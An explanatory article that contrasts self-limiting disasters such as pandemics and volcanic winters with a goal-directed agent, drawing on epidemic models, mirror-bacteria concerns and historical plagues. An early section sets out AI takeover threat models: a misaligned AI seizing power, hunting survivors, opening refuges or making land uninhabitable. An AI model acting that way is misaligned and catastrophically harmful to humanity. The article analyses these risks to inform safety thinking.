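# Self-limiting and non-self-limiting global catastrophes: why pandemics and climate shocks tend to leave survivors, and whether an intelligent agent would

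## The argument and the terms it needs

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm to people across the whole world, such as a large nuclear war, a severe pandemic or an eruption that dims the sun for years. Human extinction is the death of every human being. It is much easier to describe a disaster that kills most people than one that kills everyone. Doctors call an illness self-limiting when it runs its course without treatment, and the word also fits many disasters. A *self-limiting catastrophe* is one whose danger to each remaining person falls as people die or time passes, so that it ends with survivors. In a *non-self-limiting catastrophe*, the danger does not fall in this way, and the killing can continue until no one is left.

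Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this contrast to explain why they fear a powerful AI more than a plague or a nuclear winter. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most disasters have no aim, and the danger they pose to each remaining person falls as they proceed.
2. They therefore stop short of everyone.
3. The survivors keep land and resources and can rebuild.
4. An agent with aims need not stop where a blind process does.

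People state this idea more often than they name it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, stated it in 2022, around a public question session on the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a series of debates among AI researchers. A reader had asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, was a greater threat than an engineered pandemic. Soares answered that it is tricky to wipe out humanity entirely without optimising for that in particular. Nuclear war, climate change and even extremely bad natural pandemics looked to him like global catastrophes at most. But he allowed that a pathogen designed for the purpose might be an easier way to kill everyone than building an AGI. AI worried him because companies spend billions on it, while nobody spends on that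 scale on viruses meant to end humanity. He therefore distinguishes disasters by whether something steers them, and an engineered disease can fall into either group.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), had already reached much the same conclusion by classifying risks. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone. The argument about survivors concerns e. They argue that a catastrophe has to reach everyone to kill everyone directly, and they see few ways for that to happen. It could be present everywhere that people could plausibly live, like the radiation from a nearby gamma-ray burst. People could carry it with them, as they carry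 an infection with a long incubation period. Otherwise, a disaster would reach everyone only through extraordinary bad luck, or because somebody, human or machine, set out to reach them all. Such an actor can also anticipate plans for survival and respond to them.

The argument needs the word "most" because a gamma-ray burst is an exception. It has no aim and is over quickly, but it could still kill everyone because it strikes everywhere at once. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) estimate in *Extinction of the human species* that stellar events that could badly deplete the ozone layer occur in the Earth's vicinity once every 250 to 500 million years, so this exception is remote in practice. A less remote one may be "mirror bacteria", hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for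 a halt to work towards them, arguing that they would probably escape some of the usual limits on bacteria by resisting predators and evading the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

### Catastrophe, extinction and recovery

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that "global catastrophe" has no single precise definition. Some writers set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and others at the death of a tenth of humanity. Both thresholds are far below extinction. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for a good future, so people can survive one.

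Definitions of extinction also vary. Some forecasting studies count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, which makes their probability estimates a little higher than if they counted only the death of every person.

*Recovery* means that survivors return to large numbers and to an industrial civilisation. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, stress that survivors may have to rebuild in small, isolated communities without world trade. The minimum number of people needed for recovery is uncertain. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) took 100 people living close together as his working minimum, because groups of about seventy seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the New World. He supposed that humanity could then regain its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years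 if it grew as fast as early farmers did. If the survivors were scattered and unable to meet, he thought recovery might require many thousands of them.

In a population of 8 billion, raising the death toll from 98% to 99% means 80 million more deaths, as does raising it from 99% to 100%. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Coghlan quotes at length in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors could still have descendants, who might achieve what humanity has not yet achieved, above all, Parfit thought, in ethics.

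Most people do not seem to share that ranking. According to The Psychologist, when researchers gave members of the British public a version of the comparison with 80% dead instead of 99%, fewer than a quarter judged the last step, from 80% dead to extinction, to be the greater loss. Researchers can study whether a given disaster would cause extinction without settling how bad extinction would be.

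### How much danger extinction takes

Simple arithmetic on a round population of 8 billion shows how far apart "nearly everyone" and "everyone" are. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Let H be the *cumulative hazard*, the total danger that a person faces over the whole catastrophe. Each small slice of danger can kill only people whom the earlier slices left alive, and for that reason the surviving share shrinks exponentially:

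survivors = 8 billion × e^(−H)

An H of 1 leaves about 37% of people alive. The *kill fraction* is the share of all living people who die.

| Kill fraction | Cumulative hazard H | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 4 billion |
| 90% | 2.3 | 800 million |
| 99% | 4.6 | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 800,000 |
| 99.99994% | 14.3 | 5,000 |
| 99.999988% | 15.9 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999988% | 18.2 | 100 |

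Each additional 2.3 of hazard kills nine-tenths of the people who remain. A catastrophe that would have killed 90% of people would need nearly seven times as much total hazard to leave fewer than 1,000 alive. Seven such catastrophes in a row, with no births in between, would leave 800 people. Luisa Rodriguez also examines the case in the 99.99% row in her essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, and she thinks humanity would be fairly unlikely to die out as a direct result even then.

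The total, H, also depends on how fast the danger fades. Suppose the danger starts at 1 per year, a level that would kill 63% of people within a year if it held steady. If it halves every year, H reaches 1.4 and 1.9 billion people survive. If it halves every ten years, H reaches 14.4 and about 4,300 people survive. If it never falls, the expected number of survivors drops below one after 23 years. So a falling danger leaves survivors only if it falls fast enough to keep H well under about 16, a condition that the short form of the argument leaves out.

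The formula assumes that everyone faces the same danger, but some people are better protected than others. If 99.9% of people face an H of 20 and the remaining 0.1%, on remote islands or in well-stocked shelters, face an H of 1, about 2.9 million people survive, nearly all of them from the protected group. If everyone faced the average H of that population instead, about 17 people would survive.

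Hanson reached a similar conclusion from the statistics of disasters. He took the pattern that links the size of wars to their frequency and extended it to wars far larger than any on record, in two ways. In one version people hardly differ in their ability to withstand the disaster, so once it is strong enough to kill everyone, it does. On that assumption an event that destroys humanity has a chance of roughly one in a thousand each year. In the other version people differ a lot, and the number killed, D, follows

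1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the total population and S is the severity, roughly the number that the disaster would kill if there were no limit on victims. When S equals T, half the population dies. For the disaster to leave only 100 people out of 8 billion, S would have to be about 80 million times T. The yearly chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people drops to one in 500,000.

Those probabilities deserve little trust on their own, because no war in the data killed anything like most of humanity and Hanson himself calls the analysis very crude. The gap between them is more informative, because it comes entirely from an assumption about how much people differ. An enemy who looked for the best-protected people first would tend to make that assumption false.

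### How a catastrophe ends early

A catastrophe can leave survivors because it runs out of people it can reach. As an epidemic spreads, infected people meet fewer people who can still catch the disease, because the others have recovered or died. Once the number who can still catch it falls below a certain threshold, the infection dies out.

A catastrophe can also end because its cause decays. Smoke from burning cities can block sunlight for years, but it eventually leaves the upper atmosphere, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many people are still alive. This helps only those who can feed themselves until the light returns, so survival depends as much on stored food and cold-tolerant crops as on how quickly the smoke clears.

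The remaining possibility is that there are *refuges*, meaning places or groups that the catastrophe reaches only weakly or not at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples as groups that an infection would have to reach to kill everyone directly. A refuge can save people even while the danger outside stays as high as ever, provided that nobody has to leave too soon. Hanson adds that desperate outsiders might loot a refuge, so it may need to be remote, well defended or secret.

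These limits can fail when disasters combine. Two disasters that would each leave many survivors leave far fewer when one closely follows the other, because their harms add up and the survivors of the first face the second with less food, medicine and government. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins find that most of the risks they review are unlikely to end the species in isolation, and they take combinations seriously for that reason. The possibility of combined disasters is the best objection to the claim that blind disasters tend to leave survivors, and it does not involve AI.

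### What an agent would change

An agent trying to kill everyone would need a different method to overcome each limit on a catastrophe. It would have to search for people the first attack missed, renew a cause that was fading, and find and open the refuges. An agent that could do one of these well might not be able to do the others.

An AI might also kill the survivors without hunting them. The article *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from AISafety.info, grants that humans are resilient and that many would live through a nuclear war. It then compares a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) to a technological civilisation, which is not confined to a blast radius or stopped by antibodies. If such an AI held uncontested power and kept building factories, power plants and computers, people in remote places might die as the construction covered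 their land or ruined the climate. On this account, the danger to the remaining people rises with time. The article admits that this assumes a great deal, including that the AI wins outright and does not care about people even slightly.

Debates about survivors often mix up three questions that need different evidence. One is whether an AI *could* kill everyone, which depends on weapons, logistics and the number of places where people can hide. A researcher from RAND, an American policy institute that has used scenarios to study this question, wrote in Scientific American that it is not absurd to say an AI could.

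Another question is whether an AI would choose to exterminate humanity. The reader who had questioned Soares objected that an AI whose job was to sell steel at a profit would look for the cheapest and safest way to do so, and that killing everyone is about the most expensive and risky plan there is. This objection could be right even if the AI had every weapon it needed. Soares and others hold that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons not to stop. Nobody has observed such a case, so the strength of those reasons is open to argument.

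The last question is whether survivors could rebuild under an AI that remained in power. After a plague or a volcanic winter, the farmland, mines and libraries are still there, and nobody else is using them. After an AI takeover (the seizure of effectively all power by misaligned AI systems), a few million people might live on for generations but never regain control of any of these resources. That would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, and the table of survivors above would not show it.

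## Why epidemic models say a disease usually dies out before its hosts

Infectious disease has a better-developed theory of how it ends than any other blind disaster. Modellers still build on the equations for the course of an epidemic that W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published in 1927. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, call that paper the highlight of the field and regret that people often remember only its simplest special case. That case is enough to show why an epidemic can stop before it reaches everyone, and how little this helps against a disease that spreads very easily.

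### The simplest epidemic

Suppose that everyone mixes at random with everyone else, that nobody is born during the epidemic and that nobody catches the disease twice. Let S be the number of healthy people who can still catch it, and I the number who are infectious at the moment. Two equations describe how these numbers change:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

The constant β measures how readily the infection passes from an infectious person to a healthy one. The constant γ is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. New infections move people from S to I at the rate βSI, and people leave I at the rate γI.

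The second equation can be written as dI/dt = (βS − γ)I. Infections therefore rise while S is above γ/β and fall once it is below, regardless of how many people are already infected.

It also doesn't matter whether people leave the infectious group (I) by recovering or by dying. Recovered people are immune, and they take up contacts that infectious people might otherwise have had with someone who could catch the disease. When people die, contacts with them stop. Either way, each infectious person passes the disease to fewer others, and eventually to fewer than one on average. In this model, even a disease that killed everyone it infected would run out of hosts it could reach.

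*R0* is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune yet. If the population starts at N, then R0 = βN/γ, and infections begin to fall when the share of people who have not caught the disease drops to 1/R0. With 8 billion people and an R0 of 3, infections begin to fall when about 2.7 billion people have not yet caught it.

Many of those 2.7 billion will catch it anyway. At the turning point more people are infectious than at any other time, and each of them still infects nearly one other person. Epidemiologists call these later infections the *overshoot*, and at an R0 of 3 they reach another 27% of the population.

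### How many people escape infection

At each moment a healthy person faces a danger of infection equal to βI. The sum of that danger over the whole epidemic is the cumulative hazard H (here a hazard of infection, which need not mean death), and the share of people who escape is e^(−H). If a share s escapes, then N(1 − s) people catch the disease, and each is infectious for 1/γ on average. The hazard is then βN(1 − s)/γ, which equals R0(1 − s). This gives the *final-size equation*:

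s = e^(−R0(1−s))

The share s appears on both sides of the equation because the number of people who catch the disease determines the risk to everyone else. Diekmann and colleagues describe the equation as a consistency condition, meaning that the share of people who escape must equal each person's chance of escaping. The equation does not include the disease's speed or deadliness.

In a perfectly mixed population of 8 billion, about 6% of people, or 476 million, never catch a disease with an R0 of 3. With an R0 of 10, about 360,000 never catch it, and with an R0 of 20, about 16. Measles is one of the most contagious human diseases, and textbook estimates put its R0 at about 12 to 18. If a new disease were equally contagious and no one had immunity, between about 120 and 49,000 people would never catch it.

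The equation also limits how many people a single epidemic can kill. Since 1 − s cannot exceed 1, H cannot exceed R0. It takes an H of about 16 to leave fewer than 1,000 survivors out of 8 billion people, so a disease with an R0 of 3 could not do that in a single epidemic even if every infection were fatal. Burn-out alone is therefore good protection against a moderately contagious disease, but a disease with an R0 of 20, which would spread more easily than measles, could leave that few survivors.

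### Deadliness, differences between people, and behaviour

Some people also survive a disease after catching it. If a disease with an R0 of 20 killed 99% of those it infected, it would miss only 16 people, but 80 million others would catch it and recover. A disease that infected everyone would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors only if no more than about 6 in every 10 million people recovered. Incomplete lethality is by far the largest protection in these calculations, and it doesn't depend on how people mix.

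People also differ in how easily they catch a disease. The most susceptible tend to catch it early, and the infection then has a harder time among the rest. Diekmann and colleagues give a formula for a population whose susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative. If the average susceptibility is 1 and the variance is 1/p, the share that escapes is (1 + H/p)^(−p), where H is the hazard to a person of average susceptibility. Applied to 8 billion people, the two formulas give these numbers who never catch the disease:

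| R0 | Everyone equally susceptible | Variance 0.1 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 476 million | 715 million | 2.7 billion |
| 10 | 363,000 | 7.9 million | 800 million |
| 20 | 16 | 135,000 | 400 million |

A variance of 0.1 means that people's susceptibility typically differs from the average by about a third. At an R0 of 20, even this small variation raises the number of people who escape infection from 16 to 135,000. With a variance of 1, a tenth of the population is at most about a tenth as susceptible as average, and the share that escapes is exactly 1/R0.

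The large numbers in the right-hand columns come from the bottom end of the curve, the people whom the disease almost never infects. Nobody knows how many such people there would be for a disease that does not exist yet. Hanson's extrapolation from wars had the same weakness.

Separation is an extreme form of uneven mixing. If two groups never meet and the infection enters only one of them, nothing changes for the other, as Diekmann and colleagues point out. The second group escapes this epidemic, but all its members can still catch the disease in the next one. If the groups do meet, the epidemic always leaves behind a population in which an infected person would infect fewer than one other on average. If the disease returned to such a population, the new outbreak would stay about as small as the number of cases that started it, according to *The effect of host population heterogeneity on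 epidemic outbreaks* (2023). That holds only while the survivors live as they did during the epidemic. If they crowded together afterwards, or had many children, the average could rise above one again.

Fear also reduces contact, as people who see their neighbours dying stay at home and governments close borders. Diekmann and colleagues expect models with this kind of feedback to show a smaller overshoot. If people reacted just strongly enough to prevent the overshoot, the share that escaped infection would be 1/R0, which at an R0 of 20 means 400 million people, compared with 16 people in the simple model. Even more would escape if people kept apart until the infection had disappeared everywhere, but it would start to spread again if they went back to normal while it was still circulating. Diekmann and colleagues think it virtually impossible to separate the effect of behaviour from other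 effects in data from a real epidemic, because the pathogen also mutates, immunity wanes, the seasons change and vaccines arrive.

### When a thinner population does not slow the disease

In the equations so far, halving the population halves the number of contacts each person has. Epidemiologists call this *density-dependent transmission*. It describes strangers passing a cold in a crowd reasonably well, but it fits less clearly when people have a family, a workplace and a market to go to, because they may keep seeing about as many others as before until very few are left. In *frequency-dependent transmission*, each person keeps the same number of contacts however small the population becomes. Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues (2011), in *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, write the rate of new infections as βSI for density-dependent transmission and βSI/N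 for frequency-dependent transmission, where N is now the number of people alive at the time. Modellers have usually reserved frequency-dependent transmission for sexually transmitted and insect-borne diseases.

While the population stays the same size, the choice makes no difference. It makes all the difference when a disease kills everyone it infects. Then the living are either healthy or infectious, so N = S + I, and the equations become:

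dS/dt = −βSI/(S + I)

dI/dt = βSI/(S + I) − γI

Dividing each equation by its own variable gives a growth rate of βS/(S + I) − γ for I and −βI/(S + I) for S. The ratio of infectious to healthy people, I/S, grows at the difference between these rates, which is the constant β − γ. If β is larger than γ, the ratio grows exponentially without limit. The infectious make up a growing share of the people still alive, and the danger to each remaining healthy person rises towards β, so H has no upper limit. This is a non-self-limiting catastrophe in the strict sense, even though the disease has no aim.

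Suppose a disease with an R0 of 3 kills everyone it infects after an average of ten days, and 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion already have it. If transmission is density-dependent, 476 million people never catch it, but if transmission is frequency-dependent, the expected number of healthy people falls below one after about 145 days. Ferrari and colleagues put the danger zone for lethal infections at an R0 above 2. In the simple frequency-dependent model used here, which leaves out births, any R0 above 1 is enough to wipe out the population.

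However, a disease has to be almost perfectly lethal to exterminate its hosts by this route. Suppose the same disease spares 1% of the people it infects, and that they are immune afterwards. As these survivors make up more of the population, an infectious person increasingly meets people who cannot catch the disease. Under the same equations, about 7,000 people never catch it and 80 million recover.

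Ferrari and colleagues found evidence of both frequency-dependent and density-dependent transmission in people, depending on the comparison. Between populations of different sizes, transmission looks frequency-dependent. The R0 of measles, for example, hardly varies with the size of the community. Surveys of populations from a few hundred people to more than 10 million also show no tendency for people to catch hepatitis B younger in the larger ones. They would catch it younger there if more neighbours meant more contacts. Within a single population, though, epidemics behave as if density mattered. Vaccination campaigns have stopped smallpox by pushing the number of susceptible people below a threshold.

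Ferrari and colleagues' explanation is that people meet only a small circle of others. They simulated epidemics on networks of 100 to 10,000 individuals in which each could infect only its own contacts. When an infected individual dropped out, its neighbours lost a contact. The infection also tended to reach the best-connected individuals early and then pass to those with fewer links, so it slowed as it spread. Yet transmission could still look frequency-dependent when they compared networks of different sizes. This suggests that a lethal disease with a measles-like R0 in every town would not necessarily keep spreading at full strength as a town emptied.

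Whether survivors stay where they are or move closer together may matter as much. *Species decline and extinction* (2010) says that equations for frequency-dependent transmission fit hosts that abandon part of their range and move closer together as their numbers fall, while equations for density-dependent transmission fit hosts that stay where they are. After a terrible plague, people might do either. Farmers could stay on their land, or a region's survivors could gather in one town for food and protection, which would maintain the contact the infection needs to spread.

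Transmission cannot stay purely frequency-dependent as a population collapses, because the last few hosts have too few others left to meet as many as before. *Frequency‐dependent transmission of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in eastern newts*, a study of a fungus that infects newts, makes this point about very sparse populations. Once transmission becomes density-dependent, extinction is no longer certain, but by then so few animals are left that bad luck can kill the rest.

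The density threshold is central to the theory, but direct evidence for it is fairly rare, and support from wild populations is limited. *Experimental evidence of a pathogen invasion threshold* (Dallas, Krkošek and Drake, 2018) describes itself as one of the first clear experimental demonstrations. The experiment exposed 90 small populations of water fleas, at six densities from 20 to 640 animals per litre, to a fungus that spreads through the water. The fungus never became established at the two lowest densities, and infections rose sharply between 80 and 160 animals per litre. The populations were tiny, with only one or two fleas in a tube at the lowest densities, so the experiment supports the principle but gives little indication of where a threshold would lie for people.

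### Reservoirs, small populations and failed recovery

The ecologists De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction*, reviewed how a disease can still destroy its hosts. They started from the simplest models, with one host species and density-dependent transmission, in which the parasite always dies out first. They then compared the theoretical exceptions with field studies, and only one of the 43 empirical papers they reviewed gave direct evidence that a pathogen had caused an extinction. The factors field researchers cited most often were a small population before the epidemic and a *reservoir*, meaning another species, or soil or water, where the pathogen can persist without the threatened host.

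A disease burns out because it spreads less as its hosts become scarce, and a reservoir removes that link. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) explains that tolerant animals keep producing the infection while the vulnerable species declines towards zero. In terms of hazard, a reservoir adds a fixed amount to H every year, however few of the vulnerable species remain.

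Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue in response to novel infectious diseases*, measured the effect in a simulation that followed individual animals through infection, death, recovery and breeding. They ran each combination of conditions 2,500 times. When the infection spread only between hosts, at a rate that depended on host density, it often died out by chance as host numbers fell, and the population recovered. When a reservoir added a constant chance of infection, extinction became more likely. Hosts had the best prospects when they could recover and become immune, and larger populations did better than small ones, even though they had larger outbreaks.

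In many of the runs, the hosts evolved out of danger because animals with a protective gene variant survived and bred. This process would do little to protect people in a fast epidemic, because a human generation lasts decades. Only variation that people already carry could help in time.

A pathogen that multiplies outside its hosts is more dangerous to them than one that merely survives there. In *Infection-induced host extinction*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a model, with frogs and a skin fungus in mind, in which the pathogen lives in the water as well as in the animals. Spread between animals was density-dependent, which by the usual argument should prevent extinction, but the hosts could still die out. If the pathogen reproduces in the water faster than it dies there, it settles at a steady level even without frogs. Every frog then faces a constant danger of infection, and the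 species dies out if infected animals die too soon and breed too little for births to keep up.

In the model, whether the frogs survive depends on their birth rate. With the values used for the pathogen and the death rates, frogs that produce fewer than about 0.09 young per adult per day die out, although a healthy population could grow at any rate above 0.05. The frogs in the baseline case produce 0.55 and persist. Several of these values are assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to other species that breed slowly, including people, who breed very slowly. The fastest-growing countries grow by 3 or 4% a year, so infections from a permanent reservoir would eventually cause extinction if they killed a larger share of the population than that each year.

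A run of bad luck that would not matter among millions can wipe out a population of a few dozen. Small groups may also fail to reproduce because individuals can't find mates or cooperation breaks down, which ecologists call an *Allee effect*. Under a strong Allee effect, a population below some critical size W shrinks even when it is healthy.

*Species decline and extinction* combined density-dependent transmission with a strong Allee effect, in which a population smaller than W can no longer replace itself. Infections fall once the number of healthy hosts drops below γ/β. If γ/β is far above W, hosts and disease can coexist stably. If it is below W, or only a little above it, the disease pushes the population below W. The pathogen then runs out of hosts, as the simplest model predicts, but the hosts die out too. Without the Allee effect, some hosts always survive in the same model.

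For people, this matters mainly at high R0. A perfectly mixed epidemic with an R0 of 20 would miss 16 people, far fewer than Hanson's working minimum for rebuilding, and they would probably be on different continents. A disease that missed 476 million people would leave far more than any such minimum.

Humanity starts without the two weaknesses that field studies report most often in animals. It is numerous and lives on every continent, and the animal reservoirs of known human diseases normally infect only a small share of people in any year. Nothing in the models implies that both conditions would hold for every organism someone might design.

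### Must a deadly disease spread poorly?

A germ that kills quickly lowers its own R0, because it raises γ, the rate at which people stop being infectious, which is the sum of the rate at which they recover and the rate at which they die. Suppose an infectious person infects one other every two days and recovers after ten days on average, which gives an R0 of 5. If the disease also killed people at four times the rate at which they recovered, the average infection would last two days and R0 would drop to 1. This effect gives some basis to the common claims that a germ cannot be both very deadly and very contagious, and that it will grow milder with time because killing its host does it no good.

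Deadliness can also help a germ spread, for instance when multiplying faster in the body makes it both more harmful and more contagious. Biologists call the tension between the two effects the trade-off between *virulence*, the harm a germ does to its host, and transmission. Natural selection then favours the level of harm that produces the most new infections, which need not be mild. If transmission rises with the square root of the death rate, for example, the strain with the highest R0 is the one whose death rate equals its recovery rate, and it kills half of the people it infects.

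The classic example from nature is the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced in 1950 to control rabbits. It killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but within a few years somewhat less deadly strains had displaced the original, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and passed on more infections. Those strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected. Such a shift also takes many rounds of infection, so a single fast epidemic might be over before the pathogen became much less deadly.

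The trade-off applies only if death cuts the infectious period short. When people die long after they have infected others, the death rate hardly affects R0. HIV kills nearly everyone who goes without treatment, but usually takes about ten years to do so, and it has spread across the world. Transmission before symptoms also weakens the protection that comes from changes in behaviour, because people can't avoid those who do not yet seem ill.

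But a long delay between infection and death does not by itself stop a disease from burning out. *Times from infection to disease induced death and their influence* (2018) proves that, under a broad form of density-dependent transmission, fatal diseases cannot drive their hosts to extinction, however long or variable that delay is. Very infectious diseases can still cause a drastic decline in the host population. So the popular claim is a poor reason for confidence, and better reasons come from how people mix and how many recover.

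### Mirror bacteria

The mirror bacterium is the proposed organism that most closely fits the worst of these conditions. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and other biologists called in *Science* for a halt to work toward making one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought making one would take at least another decade.

If mirror bacteria multiplied in the environment, as these biologists feared, the final-size equation would not apply. People would not need to infect each other, so R0 between people could be zero, and neither fewer contacts nor a thinner population would make the remaining people safer. Sun and colleagues' frog model is closer to this case because its pathogen also sustains itself outside its hosts. Survival would depend on how much of the world the bacteria colonised, how often exposure led to infection, how often infection killed, and whether people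 could keep some places and some food free of the bacteria. Damage to crops and livestock could also kill people the bacteria never infected.

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so nobody has measured any of these quantities. It might not find enough to eat, because many nutrients in nature also have a handedness and would be of little use to it. The danger would depend greatly on whether it grew slowly in a few habitats or flourished in soil everywhere.

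The yearly hazard would also determine how much time people had to respond. If deaths exceeded births by 5% of the population each year, a population of 8 billion would take about 450 years to fall to one person, leaving centuries to find treatments or build shelters.

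## What past epidemics, species losses and eradication campaigns show

Most epidemic models leave survivors, but some do not, depending on their assumptions about contact and reservoirs. Nobody can test those assumptions on people, so the historical record serves as a rough substitute. Epidemics have killed up to nine-tenths of the people in whole regions, and disease has helped wipe out some animal species. People have also set out to exterminate viruses, parasites and rats, and those campaigns are the closest thing on record to an intelligent agent pursuing the last survivors.

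### How many people past epidemics killed

The Black Death, an epidemic of bubonic plague, reached Sicily in October 1347 and crossed Europe within about five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the death toll at 30 to 50% of the population of Europe and the Middle East, and cites other estimates as high as 60%. Its own average for 274 European localities, weighted by population, is 40%.

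Death rates in the Black Death varied widely around the average. About 80% of people died in Trento, 45% in nearby Verona, and relatively few in Milan. Jedwab and colleagues found that a city's size, density and trade did not predict its death rate, and almost nothing else about it did either.

Written records of Black Death deaths survive for only a few regions, and historians have often applied those figures to the rest of Europe. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, tested this practice by comparing pollen preserved in lakes and wetlands at 261 sites from the centuries before and after the plague. Medieval grain farming needed many workers, so a region that lost half its people should show a sharp drop in cereal pollen. Cereal pollen fell steeply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central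 Italy, but it held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia. A uniform loss of half the population now looks very unlikely. However, pollen can't be used to count deaths, and the study had no sites in the Low Countries or central and northern England.

Plague killed about 70 to 80% of the people who fell ill. A death toll of 40% of the population therefore implies that nearly half never fell ill and a smaller group recovered. Both of these ways of surviving, which the models describe, seem to have mattered.

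The disease also had a reservoir in rodents, and it kept coming back. According to *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London*, the first wave killed 30 to 60% of affected populations in England and the second, in 1361, another 10 to 30%. Further epidemics followed every 10 to 20 years for about three centuries. These later outbreaks tended to be concentrated in towns, and the population stagnated. If each had killed a fifth of the whole country, at intervals of 15 years, the average loss would have been about 1.5% a year. That is more than medieval populations usually grew, so England's population might have shrunk for as long as the plague lasted.

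The losses in the Americas after 1492 were greater. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published regional estimates to put the population before Europeans came at 60.5 million. They estimate that 90% of it was gone by 1600, with a middle range of 87 to 92%. That range is too narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about the starting population. For 1600 they used a single figure of 6 million, although published estimates of the population after the epidemics run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. With 14.4 million survivors, the loss would be 76%. Other scholars' estimates of the loss range from 40% to about 95%.

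It took several diseases to do this. Smallpox killed perhaps 30 to 50% of the people of Mexico in 1520, and a disease called cocoliztli may have killed 80% in the 1540s. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases that arrived over the following century or so. If each had killed 30% of the people still alive, about 6% of the original population would have remained. War, slavery and forced relocation also killed people and made the epidemics worse. When most adults in a village were sick, there were too few healthy people to bring in the harvest or nurse the ill, and fewer children were born afterwards.

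The Americas are therefore the best historical example of combined disasters. Even there, the deaths amounted to about a tenth of the world's population at the time, spread over a century.

The 1918 influenza pandemic reached nearly every country within months, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that it killed 1 to 5% of people worldwide. American Samoa kept the virus out with a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population.

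| Epidemic | Estimated kill fraction | Cumulative hazard H |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza of 1918, world | 1–5% | 0.01–0.05 |
| Black Death, Europe | 30–60% | 0.4–0.9 |
| Epidemics and conquest, Americas to 1600 | 40–95% | 0.5–3.0 |

Leaving under 1,000 people alive today would take a fall of about 16 in the natural logarithm of the world's population. Even the highest estimate for the catastrophe in the Americas is less than a fifth of that, and it struck only one part of the world.

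### What the survivors inherited

Plague kills people but does not destroy their property. After the Black Death, perhaps three people were left for every five who had used the same fields, ploughs, mills and houses. Economists in the tradition of Thomas Malthus expect wages to rise in that situation because labour has become scarce and land plentiful.

Real wages rose in much of western Europe after the Black Death, but not at once. In England, crops rotted in the fields, prices jumped, and real wages fell by about 20% in the first two years. They then climbed until the middle of the fifteenth century, despite a 1349 law capping wages. In Florence, unskilled workers' real wages were already up by 87% in 1350. Income per person in northern Italy rose for the rest of the century.

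Spain did not follow the pattern. Real wages and income per person fell there up to 1400, although fewer people had died than in Italy or England. Jedwab and colleagues cite the explanation that Spain was already short of people. Its farms had land to spare, so survivors gained little from having more, and the smaller population shrank markets, so fewer people could make a living from a specialised trade.

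Every region felt both effects to some degree, but the balance between them would be different in a larger disaster. A person can farm only so much land, so after a catastrophe that killed 99% of people, more land per survivor would soon stop helping, while the loss of trade and specialists would be far worse than in 1350. Wages in medieval England are therefore weak evidence about how survivors of such a catastrophe would fare.

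The wage series may not even be very good evidence about medieval England, because they come mostly from building sites and large farms and don't record how many days a year people found work. Robb, Dittmar and colleagues (2025), in *More continuity than change following the Black Death epidemic in medieval Cambridge*, looked for the effects of better pay in people's bones and teeth, using 18 indicators of health, diet and activity. Marks of childhood stress, tuberculosis and age at death did not change significantly after the plague. Few of the later skeletons belonged to ordinary townspeople, so the study could have missed some improvement. According to the paper's historical background, England lost about half of its 5 million people and needed two or three centuries to replace them, yet no technology or body of knowledge disappeared.

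Who benefited depended on who held power. Serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's estate, weakened in western Europe after the plague but not in eastern Europe. Some people survived the disease but were killed by their neighbours. Christians in many towns blamed Jews for the plague, and Jewish communities were killed or expelled in about half of the at least 363 cities that had one.

In the Americas, the survivors did not keep the land. Much of it lay empty for a time, and Koch and colleagues estimate that about 56 million hectares of farmland, an area the size of France, went back to forest and other wild vegetation. Colonists then took the territory, and many of the survivors worked it for them as slaves or forced labourers. Latin America has more than 40 million Indigenous people today, which is a large recovery in numbers, but it took place in states that other people had founded and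 on those people's terms.

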